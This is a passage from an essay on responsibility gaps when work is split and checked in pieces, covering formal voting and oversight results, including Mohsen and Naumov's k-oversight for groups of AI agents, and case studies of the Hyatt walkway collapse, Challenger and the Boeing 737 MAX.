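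*AI and Responsibility* (2025) goes further and argues that harm caused by AI leaves an abundance of responsible people instead of a gap. Even if that many people are responsible, each may have little to answer for. Matthias has turned to those with the most power over the technology. According to The Irish Times (2023), he says that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

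## Formal results on decisions for which no one is responsible

Whether a decision procedure can leave no one responsible for harm is partly a mathematical question. Given a definition of responsibility, we can go through every way the procedure might turn out and look for harm that no one is responsible for. Philosophers and computer scientists have done this for votes, chains of decisions and groups of AI agents, and their answers depend heavily on the definition they choose.

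### Three majorities and a unanimous objection

Suppose an AI system writes a hospital pharmacy program made up of a stock list, a dose calculator and a label printer. Three reviewers each examine the whole program and vote on whether each component is safe. The hospital will release the program if every component wins a majority. Each reviewer objects to a different component.

| | Stock list | Dose calculator | Label printer | Whole program |
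|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | unsafe | safe | safe | unsafe |
| David | safe | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
| Maria | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Majority | safe | safe | safe | unsafe |

Every component passes by two votes to one, so the hospital releases a program that all three reviewers think is unsafe. Philosophers call this pattern the discursive dilemma.

Voting on sub-questions is a form of task decomposition. The hospital split the question "Is the program safe?" into three smaller ones and combined the answers by a fixed rule, which took the place of an integrator. Nobody asked the reviewers the larger question, on which they would have voted three to none against release. The hospital might even have done better with fewer votes, by giving each reviewer just one component. In four of the six possible assignments, at least one reviewer would get the component they object to and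 stop the release.

All three reviewers expect harm, but it is unclear whom we could blame for the release. This isn't emergent harm, because the reviewers disagree about every component, so someone has misjudged each one.

The philosopher Philip Pettit concluded from cases like this that we cannot hold any of the members responsible, since they all opposed the decision. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), he argues that a company can be fully responsible for something when its members are not, because the members may have excuses that the company lacks. Anna can say that she thought the program unsafe and answered every question honestly, but the hospital has no such excuse because it chose the voting rule.

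List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, also argues that groups can be responsible, but warns against inferring that a group is responsible just because no individual is. If an unforeseeable crush of pedestrians injures people in a town centre and nobody did anything wrong, it makes no sense to blame the crowd. List holds that a group can be responsible only if it can make moral judgements and act on them, has access to the information it needs, and controls its choices. A hospital may meet these conditions, but three freelancers who review one program and never meet again probably don't.

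Braham and van Hees think Pettit was too quick to conclude that the individuals weren't responsible. Their test is whether each reviewer had a reasonable alternative that would have made them less likely to cause the release. Anna voted for the dose calculator, which passed by a single vote, so she could have stopped the release by voting against it. David and Maria could each have stopped it too.

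To do so, they would have had to vote against a component they believed was safe. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), consider such tactical voting a reasonable alternative, but Pettit does not. They call the void in Pettit's analysis a "normative void" because it exists only if a moral rule forbids voting this way.

Pettit's assumption seems more plausible for reviewers, whose job is to report honestly on each piece, than for the many committees where tactical voting is normal. If Anna rejected a sound calculator, engineers would waste time looking for a fault in it, and the record would mislead whoever relied on it later. The hospital could avoid the problem by letting any reviewer object to the program as a whole. Anna would then have an honest way to stop the release, and neither side of the dispute could excuse her for not using it.

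### When no vote is the cautious one

Braham and van Hees's reply works in the pharmacy case because a vote of "unsafe" can only make release less likely, so voting against everything is always the most cautious choice. If all three reviewers did that, the hospital would not release the program. If the hospital does release it, at least one of them could have voted more cautiously.

Under some procedures, reviewers have no cautious way to vote. Suppose the calculator and the printer can each work in milligrams or micrograms, and the program is safe only if both use the same unit. The hospital asks the three reviewers whether the calculator uses milligrams and whether the printer does. It releases the program if the two majority answers match. All three reviewers answer yes to both questions, but the printer uses micrograms, and patients receive labels with the wrong dose.

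Without knowing how the others would vote, Anna could not have found a ballot that was at least as good as her own at preventing release in every case and better in some. Changing her answer about the printer to no might have made the majority answers differ, which would have stopped the release. But if the majority had said that the calculator used micrograms, the same change might have made the answers match and caused the release. The same is true of David and Maria. If we hold people responsible only when they passed up a safer ballot of this kind, none of the three is responsible for the release, even though all of them were free to vote tactically.

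Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, report that in 2022 Hein Duijf and Frederik van De Putte used a definition based on best efforts to work out exactly which procedures of this general kind are free of voids. The matching rule can produce voids. Duijf and van De Putte's answer therefore lies between Pettit's and that of Braham and van Hees, because the original dilemma has no void if tactical voting is acceptable, but other ways of voting on sub-questions do have voids.

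This matters for emergent harm, which often arises because two pieces fit badly together. If a planner collects neutral facts about each piece and feeds them into a formula, every reviewer may be left without a cautious answer to give. If the planner instead asks each reviewer whether they object to the release, they can answer cautiously by objecting. A reviewer who misread the printer's manual may still be responsible for the wrong answer, even if not for the release.

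### The price of ruling out voids

Braham and van Hees illustrate such divided responsibility with an economics department that has to hire one of three candidates. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, and Charlie is an economic statistician. The committee's votes are tied, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice helped cause the tie, and could have made the hiring of a social choice theorist less likely by voting for Charlie. That member is therefore responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist, but not for the hiring of a man. The reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the outcome.

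Braham and van Hees prove that if a procedure never produces a void and never fragments responsibility, it has a dictator, by which they mean a person who can force any of the possible outcomes, whatever the others do. A procedure without a dictator can therefore rule out voids only if it allows fragmented responsibility, and even then it may produce voids.

The theorem requires at least three possible outcomes, and a yes-or-no vote can avoid both problems. For example, a majority vote between releasing a program and refusing it has no dictator, and by Braham and van Hees's test, everyone on the winning side who thought their vote might matter is responsible. With only two outcomes, there are also no separate features to divide among the voters.

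Adding a third option can bring fragmentation back. Suppose any reviewer can have the program withdrawn, any reviewer can postpone it if nobody withdraws it, and the hospital releases it only if all three choose release. Braham and van Hees analyse an abstract game with these rules. If all three choose release, each certain that the others will too, they are all responsible for the same features of the outcome. If one reviewer withdraws the program instead, that reviewer is responsible for every feature of the outcome, and the other two are responsible only for the hospital not postponing it. The theorem guarantees that every procedure it covers has at least one case of fragmentation, but not that the case is likely.

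Braham and van Hees also assume that people understand the decision they face and that all their alternatives are reasonable. They count every feature of an outcome, including trivial ones such as whether the new employee is bald. They doubt that the unavoidable voids concern only trivial features, because their proof does not need every feature, but they have not established which ones it does need.

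For a chain of reviewers with several possible results, the theorem leaves an organisation three choices. It can give one person the power to force any result, accept that nobody will be responsible for some features of the outcome, or divide responsibility among several people. Braham and van Hees prefer dividing responsibility, because a person who decides alone loses the benefit of what others know, and leaving nobody responsible lets culpable managers escape blame. The drawback is that people who want to avoid blame can argue about how much their part matters.

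Fragmentation helps only if someone is responsible for the harm. In the housing-benefit renewal, one reviewer might be responsible for the deadline, another for the certificate and another for the rule that closes files. If nobody is responsible for tenants losing money they are entitled to, the procedure still has a void for the outcome that matters most.

Such a void can arise when everyone has a justified but false belief that leads them to rule out what then happens. Braham and van Hees call this an "epistemic void". They had earlier argued that it occurs only in peculiar circumstances, but by 2018 they conceded that the argument was not very convincing outside committees. Piece-by-piece checking supports the concession, because a reviewer who sees one sound piece may be justified in believing that it will do no harm.

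### Three factories and three lakes

Computer scientists who study groups of AI agents often use a stricter definition of responsibility. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) hold an agent responsible for a harm only if, at some point, it could have prevented the harm whatever the others did, rather than just made it less likely.

Mohsen and Naumov's main example has three factories on the shores of three lakes. Each factory must dump one load of pollutant. Factory 1 can use Lake A or Lake B, Factory 2 can use Lake B or Lake C, and Factory 3 can use Lake A or Lake C. Two loads in the same lake kill its fish. They count the death of fish in any lake as the harm, so that a factory cannot escape responsibility by moving the danger elsewhere.

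If the factories choose at the same time, no one is ever responsible, because no factory can guarantee that all the fish survive. Whatever Factory 1 does, the other two may both choose Lake C, and each of the other factories faces a similar risk.

Now suppose the factories choose in order and see what has happened so far. The table shows every possible result.

| Factory 1 | Factory 2 | Factory 3 | Result | Who is responsible |
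|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake A | Lake B | Lake A | Fish die | Factory 3 |
| Lake A | Lake B | Lake C | Fish survive | |
| Lake A | Lake C | Either lake | Fish die | No one |
| Lake B | Lake B | Either lake | Fish die | No one |
| Lake B | Lake C | Lake A | Fish survive | |
| Lake B | Lake C | Lake C | Fish die | Factory 3 |

Taking turns helps, because Factory 3 sometimes gets a choice that settles whether the fish live. But in four of the six harmful results, there is still no responsible factory. For example, if Factory 1 uses Lake A and Factory 2 uses Lake C, Factory 3 must add a second load to one of them. Factory 2 could have chosen Lake B, but this would not have guaranteed that the fish lived, since Factory 3 might then have chosen Lake A.

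Mohsen and Naumov next let one company run two of the factories. If it runs the first two, the void remains, because Factory 3 can still spoil any choice the company makes. The void disappears if the company runs the last two, because it can then always save the fish and is responsible whenever they die. The company can use Lakes B and C when Factory 1 uses Lake A, and Lakes C and A when Factory 1 uses Lake B.

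Factory 2's choice of Lake C made the deaths inevitable, so one could still argue that it was responsible. Mohsen and Naumov recognize this as a different kind of responsibility, called "seeing to" the harm. In a sequence of decisions, at most one agent can take the step that removes the last chance of a safe result, so this definition often identifies a culprit but never a second person who could have intervened.

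They also concede that their test can conflict with common sense. If three people vote by secret ballot to kill a cat, none could have guaranteed its survival and no single vote ensured its death, yet most people would hold all three responsible. A definition based on best efforts gives that answer, but Mohsen and Naumov say it is unclear what a best effort would be when people act in turn. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) instead calculate each agent's share of responsibility.

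Another approach is to identify who could have made sure that someone would be responsible. If Factory 2 had chosen Lake B, Factory 3 could have saved the fish and would have been responsible if they died. This makes Factory 2 "second-order" responsible for the void. We can repeat this step to define third-order responsibility and so on. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) proves that in a sequence of decisions by *d* agents, going up to order *d* removes every void. In a long chain, the resulting responsibility may be too remote to justify much blame. Second-order responsibility fits planners well, however, because they often cannot prevent a particular harm themselves but can decide whether anyone else will be able to.

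### Requiring more than one responsible agent

Mohsen and Naumov want groups of AI agents to protect against one another's errors, so they ask for more than the absence of voids. A procedure has *k*-oversight if, for every harmful outcome, at least *k* agents are responsible. One-oversight means no voids, while two-oversight means that whenever harm occurs, at least two agents each had a chance to prevent it alone.

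An example with six factories on the same lakes illustrates this. Factories 4, 5 and 6 have the same choices as Factories 1, 2 and 3, and it now takes four loads to kill the fish in a lake. If one agent controls all six factories, it can spread the loads evenly, so there is one-oversight. Suppose instead that one agent controls the first three and another the last three. Either agent can put one load into each lake. The other can then add at most two to any lake, for a total of three, which leaves the fish alive. Both agents are therefore responsible if fish die.

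Mohsen and Naumov also show that three agents with two factories each can provide two-oversight, but the third agent is unnecessary. Their first theorem generalises this. If control over a set of decisions can be divided in a way that achieves *k*-oversight, it can also be divided among just *k* agents and achieve it, so adding more agents cannot make *k*-oversight possible where *k* agents could not provide it.

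At the water plant, how decisions are divided among reviewers matters more than how many reviewers there are. Suppose six reviewers decide on one change each, and any five approvals raise the contaminant above the limit. If all six approve, the result is a void: no one is responsible by Mohsen and Naumov's test, even if everyone saw the running total. No reviewer could have guaranteed safety, because the other five changes could still have been approved. If three reviewers decide on two changes each, the case becomes three-oversight, because any of them can guarantee safety by refusing both changes and leaving only four.

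The second theorem states that an algorithm can determine whether *k*-oversight is possible, and find an arrangement that achieves it, in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, here a map of all the decision points and the options at each. The method assigns each point a number that measures how far it is from unavoidable harm:

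1. Mark every harmful ending with 0. Also mark with 0 every decision point from which all options lead to points marked 0, and repeat until there are no more. Harm is inevitable from all these points.
2. Mark with 1 every remaining point that has at least one option leading to a 0. Then add any point whose options all lead to points that already have a number.
3. Continue in the same way with 2, 3 and so on, until no new points qualify. Harm can never follow from the points that are left.

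If every possible starting point has a number of at least *k*, or no number, *k*-oversight is possible. To achieve it, the algorithm gives one agent all the points marked 1, another all the points marked 2, and so on up to *k*. At each of its points, an agent has an option that does not lead to a lower number. The process can fall by only one number at a time, so it cannot reach harm unless each agent makes a choice it could have made differently. If any possible starting point has a number below *k*, no division of control will work. In the example with three factories, the starting point gets a 1, so two-oversight is impossible.

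At the water plant, the starting point gets a 5 because harm requires five approvals. Five reviewers could therefore provide five-oversight if they took turns in an unusual way. The first would decide on every change until they approved one, the second would then take over until they approved another, and so on. Any of the five could keep the water safe by rejecting every change during their turn.

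The map may be enormous. Thirty yes-or-no decisions can produce more than a billion histories. At the water plant, we can merge histories that have the same number of decisions and approvals, which leaves only 28 points, but most work can't be summarized by such simple counts. Designers could instead describe the procedure with a compact logical formula. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) proves results that imply no fast general method can detect voids in procedures described this way unless P equals NP, which would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

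Jiang and Naumov also treat it as a defect when several agents are responsible for one harm, because each may blame the others or wait for them to act. Mohsen and Naumov regard the same situation as a safety net. Having two people who can stop a harm protects against one person's mistake, but less so if each relies on the other.

Giving several people a veto can also leave no one responsible for the opposite mistake, a wrongful refusal. Jiang and Naumov describe American states in which a death row prisoner is spared only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither is responsible, because neither could have guaranteed a reprieve alone. Changing the order in which they decide does not help. A hospital that requires every reviewer's approval has the same problem if it wrongly holds back a program that would have prevented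 overdoses.

Naumov and Tao prove that when everyone can see all earlier moves and the answer is yes or no, a procedure avoids voids in both directions only if it always reaches a point at which one person can force either answer. In their example, a dean can decide a question or pass it to a committee of three. The dean remains responsible for whatever the committee decides, and the committee members are never responsible. By this standard, managers who could have decided on a release themselves remain responsible after delegating the decision. Naumov and Tao also show that their result fails when there is a third possible answer.

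### What isolated reviewers can see and know

The agents in Mohsen and Naumov's model know exactly which point the process has reached, so they can respond to every earlier choice, which reviewers who see only isolated pieces cannot do.

When some moves are hidden, Naumov and Tao hold people responsible only if they knew how to prevent the outcome. They explain why with an example in which Alice holds a long and a short straw so that Bob cannot tell which is which. One of his two choices is certain to give him the long straw, but we would not blame him for drawing the short one, because he did not know which straw to choose.

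If we apply this condition to the company that runs Factories 2 and 3, the void returns when the company cannot see where Factory 1 dumped its load. Using Lakes B and C saves the fish only if Factory 1 chose Lake A, and using Lakes C and A saves them only if it chose Lake B. The company's other two combinations always kill fish. The company can only guess, so it is not responsible if it guesses wrong.

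Some arrangements still work when agents cannot see one another's decisions. With six factories and two agents, each agent can spread its loads over all three lakes without knowing what the other does, so two-oversight remains. With three agents it is lost, because each agent faces a lake on which the other two control all four factories. The water plant's three reviewers can also guarantee safety without seeing one another's decisions, by refusing both of their changes. Reviewers who cannot see the rest of the work may therefore need control over more of it.

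But people who can prevent a harm may have no reason to do so. Suppose the city would have introduced the housing-benefit renewal only if all three reviewers approved their pieces. Each could have protected the tenants by refusing, and knew how to refuse. All three would be responsible under both Mohsen and Naumov's test and Naumov and Tao's condition for hidden moves, so the renewal had three-oversight. Yet the reviewer of the form could not see the deadline and so had no reason to refuse. Under List's condition about access to information, this reviewer was not to blame, which is more plausible.

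The factory example hides this difficulty because everyone knows from the start what kills the fish. Mohsen and Naumov's algorithm also starts from a map with the harmful endings already marked. A planner could draw such a map for the contaminant at the water plant and use it to decide who should control which changes. To draw one for the housing benefit, the planner would first have had to realise that tenants might run out of time, and anyone who realised that could have changed the deadline instead.

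## Engineering failures in separately checked work

Engineers divided large projects and checked them in pieces long before anyone proposed doing so with AI. When such a project fails badly, official investigators usually reconstruct what each person saw and did, so we can ask whether anyone could have recognised the danger from their own part of the work.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of Kansas City's Hyatt Regency hotel, which had been open for about a year. According to the National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982), the collapse killed 113 people and injured 186. A later court decision gives the death toll as 114.

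Several firms had shared the work. G.C.E. International did the structural engineering, with Daniel Duncan as project engineer, and the firm's president, Jack Gillum, put his professional seal on the drawings. Havens Steel Company made the steel parts from its own detailed plans, called shop drawings. The contractor, the engineers and the architect all stamped the shop drawings as reviewed.

In the engineers' design, steel rods ran from the lobby ceiling down through the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor walkway. Separate nuts on the rods supported each walkway's beams, so each beam-to-rod connection carried the weight of only one walkway. Havens had trouble making the parts this way and proposed two sets of shorter rods. The upper set would hold up the fourth-floor walkway, and the lower set would hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor beams.

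If two people are hanging from a rope and the lower one lets go and grabs the other's ankles, the rope carries the same weight as before, but the upper person's hands carry twice as much. The change likewise doubled the load on the fourth-floor connections.

The table gives the figures for one connection, in thousands of pounds. The building code in effect required a connection to be at least 1.67 times as strong as its design load. The last row gives the highest load on any connection when the walkways fell, and what it would have been under the original design.

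| | Original design | As built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 20.3 | 40.7 |
| Minimum strength under the code | 33.9 | 68 |
| Average actual strength | 20.5 | 18.6 |
| Highest load that night | 11.5 | 21.4 |

Neither version met the code, but the original connections would have held that evening. The change alone might not have been fatal either. Connections designed to the code for the original load could each have held about 33,900 pounds, and the most heavily loaded one had to bear 21,400 after the change. So it probably took both errors to bring the walkways down that evening. As built, the connections could barely support the empty walkways, and the Bureau estimates that no more than 63 people were standing on them.

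The Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988) describes how the connections went unchecked. Duncan testified that he had meant Havens to design them, but his drawings made them look finished, so Havens assumed the engineers had already designed them. Havens employed engineers who could have designed the connections, but it didn't have the load information they needed. Duncan's preliminary sketches had included that information, but the final drawings left it out. In assume-guarantee terms, the sketches stated an assumption about the load that never reached the people who had to rely on it.

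Several people came close to finding the fault. A technician at G.C.E., whose job was to compare sizes and materials with the engineers' drawings, asked Duncan about the change from one rod to two. Duncan said it was basically the same as the original concept. An architect testified that Duncan had also assured him the new arrangement was sound, but Duncan had not done the calculations needed to know this. The records that the National Bureau of Standards obtained from the city's design review concern fire protection for the steel. An agency that inspected bolted connections during construction noted that it could not reach the hanging walkways.

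The engineers had one more chance to find the problem with the walkways after the lobby roof collapsed during construction. The owner paid G.C.E. an extra fee to check the design of the whole lobby. The firm reported that the walkways were satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel.

The danger lay in a single type of connection, and an engineer with the shop drawing and the loads could have found it. SGH, an engineering firm that the construction manager's insurer hired to investigate, blamed a widespread breakdown in communication. That explains why Havens lacked the loads, but not why Duncan, who knew about the change and had a duty to review it, did no calculation.

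Missouri's licensing board revoked the engineering certificates of Duncan, Gillum and the firm. Gillum objected that he could not be responsible for drawings by another company's employees, over whom he had no authority. The Missouri Court of Appeals rejected this argument in 1988. Under state law, engineers who put their seal on any of a project's plans are responsible for the whole engineering project unless they disclaim particular documents in writing. The court accepted that the danger came from a combination of acts and omissions, any one of which might have been harmless alone. It judged the engineers' conduct as a whole and upheld the finding of gross negligence, which the licensing authorities had defined as conscious indifference to a professional duty. It added that the engineers could have been disciplined even if the walkways had never fallen.

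The Missouri rule makes engineers responsible whether or not they check the work. If liability instead falls mainly on people who check, they have a reason not to. *Moral Responsibility in R&D Networks* (Doorn, 2011) describes a Texas television tower whose builders could not lift the last section of its antenna because attached equipment got in the way. They improvised an extension to the lifting gear and asked the antenna's manufacturer to review their plan. The manufacturer refused for fear of liability. The extension's bolts failed and five people died. The builders had underestimated the stress in the bolts by a factor of seven, an error the manufacturer's engineers might well have caught.

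### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Unlike the Hyatt connections, the part that failed had worried engineers for years.

Morton Thiokol, a private contractor, made the solid-fuel rocket motors that helped lift the shuttle. The company reported to project managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Those managers reported to the shuttle programme's managers in Houston, who reported to NASA headquarters in Washington. Each level relied on the one below to tell it about problems that might be serious enough to stop a launch.

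The shuttle's solid rocket motors were built in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints to keep hot gas from escaping. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the accident to the design of the joint. Thiokol, the contractor, did not accept early test results implying that the design was flawed, and NASA did not accept its own engineers' judgement that it was unacceptable. As problems with the joint became more frequent and severe, NASA played them down in briefings to management.

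The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned Marshall officials in a teleconference that cold could stiffen the O-rings and cause a disaster. The company recommended in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C), the joint temperature on the coldest earlier flight. Marshall's managers challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's managers left the call to discuss it among themselves, then returned and approved the launch, although some of their engineers still opposed it. The temperature on the launch pad the next morning was 36°F (2°C), according to Teitel.

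The people on the call had data that could have strengthened the engineers' case. They compared temperatures only among flights on which the O-rings had suffered heat damage. Some of those flights had been warm, so the cold did not seem decisive. The pattern was visible only when the flights without damage were included. All four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below had shown damage, compared with only three of about 20 warmer flights.

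The objections did not get past Marshall. According to the Rogers Commission, the people who decided to launch did not know about the recent O-ring problems, Thiokol's written advice against launching or its engineers' continuing opposition. They also did not clearly understand a separate warning from Rockwell, another contractor, about ice on the launch pad. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

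The Rogers Commission found that failed seals in one joint of the right solid rocket motor caused the Challenger disaster, and that no other part of the shuttle contributed. The danger was therefore in one piece, and the engineers who knew that piece best had pointed it out.

*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the Commission's finding that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The Commission also found that they failed to inform senior officials or act promptly, and so failed to prevent a predictable accident. By Thompson's standard, the senior officials can plead ignorance of the teleconference, unlike the managers who kept it from them. The strength of that excuse depends on whether the officials should have asked more about a part with a record of trouble.

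### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it.

Boeing added MCAS because the plane's new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how it handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing's engineers designed the software. Other Boeing employees, known as authorized representatives, checked parts of the design on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). FAA staff reviewed other parts, and a separate FAA office decided what pilots had to learn about the plane.

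This delegation was an established part of the system, but it left some checkers answering to both the regulator and their employer. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that an international panel of regulators found Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of these employees. The panel also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design and that those specialists knew too little about MCAS. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the FAA could not properly assess the certification work Boeing proposed for MCAS.

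Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. In March 2016 it extended the software to lower speeds, where a plane's tail has to move further to have the same effect. The original version could move the horizontal part of the tail by about 0.6 degrees at a time, and the revised version by up to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) says MCAS had gone from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one.

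The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) shows that Boeing approved the MCAS redesign and made a request affecting pilot training on the same morning, 30 March. Two senior Boeing managers approved the new version at 8:00. At 11:16, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The Committee could not determine whether Forkner knew. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that FAA flight-test staff had known, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training had not.

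The most important fault was that MCAS used only one sensor at a time to measure the plane's angle to the oncoming air, although the plane had two. In December 2015, an authorized representative asked whether this made MCAS vulnerable if one sensor failed. In June 2016, an adviser to the representatives asked what would happen if the sensor's data were wrong. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it did not do so in either crash. When another engineer asked whether repeated activations were a safety problem, a colleague thought not, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could gradually end up with the plane badly out of balance. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure says this happened on both planes.

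Two decisions were also dangerous in combination. The software's safety depended on pilots reacting quickly to an unwanted activation, but the manual left out MCAS, so pilots were less likely to recognise what was happening and react quickly. Boeing's internal documents put a typical pilot's reaction time at about four seconds. In 2012, a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing never gave this finding to the FAA.

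Part of the confusion was deliberate. In 2013, a group of Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS externally as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might require more certification work and pilot training. An authorized representative approved the plan. Boeing told the Committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to regulators by name and called it new. Both accounts can be true, since a regulator may receive all the relevant facts in different documents without anyone putting them together.

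The rule for approving changes to an existing aircraft made it easier to miss such connections. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule. It also found that the rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects or how systems and people interacted, because it did not require anyone to analyse every interaction across the whole aircraft. The panel warned that a complex plane can comply with every applicable regulation and still be unsafe.

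The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the 737 MAX accidents on Boeing's engineering assumptions and lack of openness, and on poor oversight by the FAA. Democratic staff wrote the Committee's report, and Republicans on the Committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. In a January 2021 agreement with American prosecutors, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, of fraud in 2022.

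### A wastewater plant before any accident

Responsibility can be unclear long before anything goes wrong. Zwart, Van de Poel and colleagues (2006) found this in *A network approach for distinguishing ethical issues in research and development*, a study of a new wastewater treatment technology in the Netherlands called Nereda. It uses bacteria that clump into dense granules and sink quickly, so a plant needs less space. Researchers had developed it in the laboratory, the engineering firm DHV was building larger versions, and the eventual users would run the plants.

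A laboratory reactor cannot show everything that a full-size plant will do. One worry was that the plant might release harmful substances as a side effect of treating the water. The researchers, engineers and users each tended to leave these secondary emissions to someone else or to a later stage. They could all do their own work competently and still not find out whether the plant would release them.

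People could name the possible harm here without having to notice a hidden clash between two pieces, but no one had clearly taken on the job of investigating it. The neighbours who walked around the icy alley were in a similar position. Doorn says research networks are prone to this because they often lack a strict hierarchy and a clear division of tasks, so people expect someone else to deal with a problem or think someone already has. Harm from a new technology often appears only once people use it, and by then the researchers may have moved on.

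There was no accident, and nobody was to blame. According to 4TU.Ethics and Technology's *Ethical aspects of upscaling an innovative water treatment technology*, the study concluded that secondary emissions needed more attention during development and that responsibilities in such a network need deliberate coordination. It also led to proposals for new technical research. We don't know whether the emissions would have done any harm, so the case shows only that a group can leave a possible harm unexamined.

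### Emergent harm or a failed local check

The Hyatt collapse took both a weak connection and a change to the rods, but it wasn't emergent harm, because nobody made a sound local check of the connection. Calculating the connection's strength would have revealed the fault in the original design, before Havens proposed any change, and a similar calculation would have stopped the change. Two firms each thought the check was the other's job, which shows how splitting work can cause people to skip a check.

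Challenger is an even weaker example of emergent harm. Thiokol's engineers checked their own part and advised against the launch, but managers overruled them. Better local checks would have helped little if the same managers could still withhold the results from the people who made the final decision.

The 737 MAX is the strongest case of emergent harm, though only part of the failure was emergent. An FAA official who knew only about the earlier version of MCAS might reasonably have let Boeing leave it out of the manual. An engineer who assumed that pilots knew about MCAS might reasonably have expected them to respond quickly. Each judgement could be sound given what that person knew, but together they left pilots unprepared. However, people could have seen from the design of MCAS alone that it relied on one sensor. Some asked about this, and at least one received a wrong answer. This was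 a failed local check, and correcting it would probably have prevented both crashes.

The wastewater plant had caused no known harm, so it cannot be a case of emergent harm. It resembles the dental practice's forgotten reminder calls, except that here people knew about the missing task. Better local checks would not have helped unless one of them covered the emissions.

None of the three disasters is as clear a case of emergent harm as the housing-benefit renewal, but this does not show that clear cases are rare. Investigators study disasters partly to find mistakes, and almost any large project contains some. A harm that builds up slowly and has no obvious culprit, such as tenants losing money over several months, is less likely to prompt an inquiry.

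The disasters suggest that narrow reviewers can notice more than their task requires. The technician at G.C.E. had to compare sizes and materials, but also asked about the rods. The authorized representative asked about the sensor. Neither needed to understand the whole project to ask a good question, but someone else had to answer it correctly. The engineers at Thiokol went further and argued against the launch, but could not prevent it.

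### How AI oversight differs

All these warnings depended on people being able to talk to one another. A reviewer in one of Ought's isolated workspaces would have had no one to ask about the second rod, and could only have rejected the piece or approved it, perhaps with a note that the integrator might never read. Isolation would also have protected reviewers' judgement from some pressure. Marshall's managers could not have argued with Thiokol's engineers if the engineers had submitted a written verdict and never joined a call, though the managers could still have ignored the verdict.

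Human projects are also slower. Havens drew its plans in early 1979, the hotel opened about a year and a half later, and the walkways stood for another year. Boeing's representative asked about the sensor almost three years before the first crash. Someone could have returned to either problem during that time. OpenAI's programming team merged about ten sets of changes a day. At that pace, a doubt about one change may not reach the right person before many other changes depend on it. The speed also helps, since a team can often undo a software change within minutes.

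The number of pieces weakens the comparison further. The six critical connections on the Hyatt's fourth-floor walkway shared one design, so one correct calculation would have covered them all. But 1,500 changes, about as many as OpenAI's team merged, form more than 1.1 million pairs that might clash, not counting larger combinations. People cannot examine every combination, and many of the changes will be unrelated, so a planner would have to decide which combinations to check.

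Engineers also have standards that much AI work lacks. The building code specified how strong a connection had to be, and the National Bureau of Standards could build copies of the connection and load them until they failed. A reviewer has no comparable test for whether a plan for reorganising a hospital will wear out its nurses. In such work, a reviewer may follow every instruction and still have no way to find the harm, which makes true emergent harm more likely than it was in Kansas City.

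The Missouri ruling depended on a person who had a professional duty and could lose their licence. Revoking a certificate protects the public by stopping an unreliable engineer from approving more buildings. A company can give similar protection by withdrawing an unreliable model, but Missouri also wanted a known individual to answer for the work. If models draw the plans, review them and put the pieces together, there may be no one who has put their seal on the whole design.

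## Why organisations miss dangers that their members could have seen

In the Hyatt, Challenger and 737 MAX cases, someone asked a good question or raised an alarm, and the project went ahead anyway. Psychologists, sociologists and engineers have long tried to explain why organisations sometimes fail to act on what their members know or could easily find out. They mostly studied reactors, aircraft and hospitals, but their explanations also lead to predictions about checking AI work in pieces.

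### Safeguards with the same gaps

The British psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a barrier, such as an inspection or an alarm, and the holes are its weaknesses. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening and closing at random, with harm occurring when they line up. Some holes are active failures, meaning errors or violations by front-line workers. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* calls others latent failures, such as a manager's poor decision or a flawed design.

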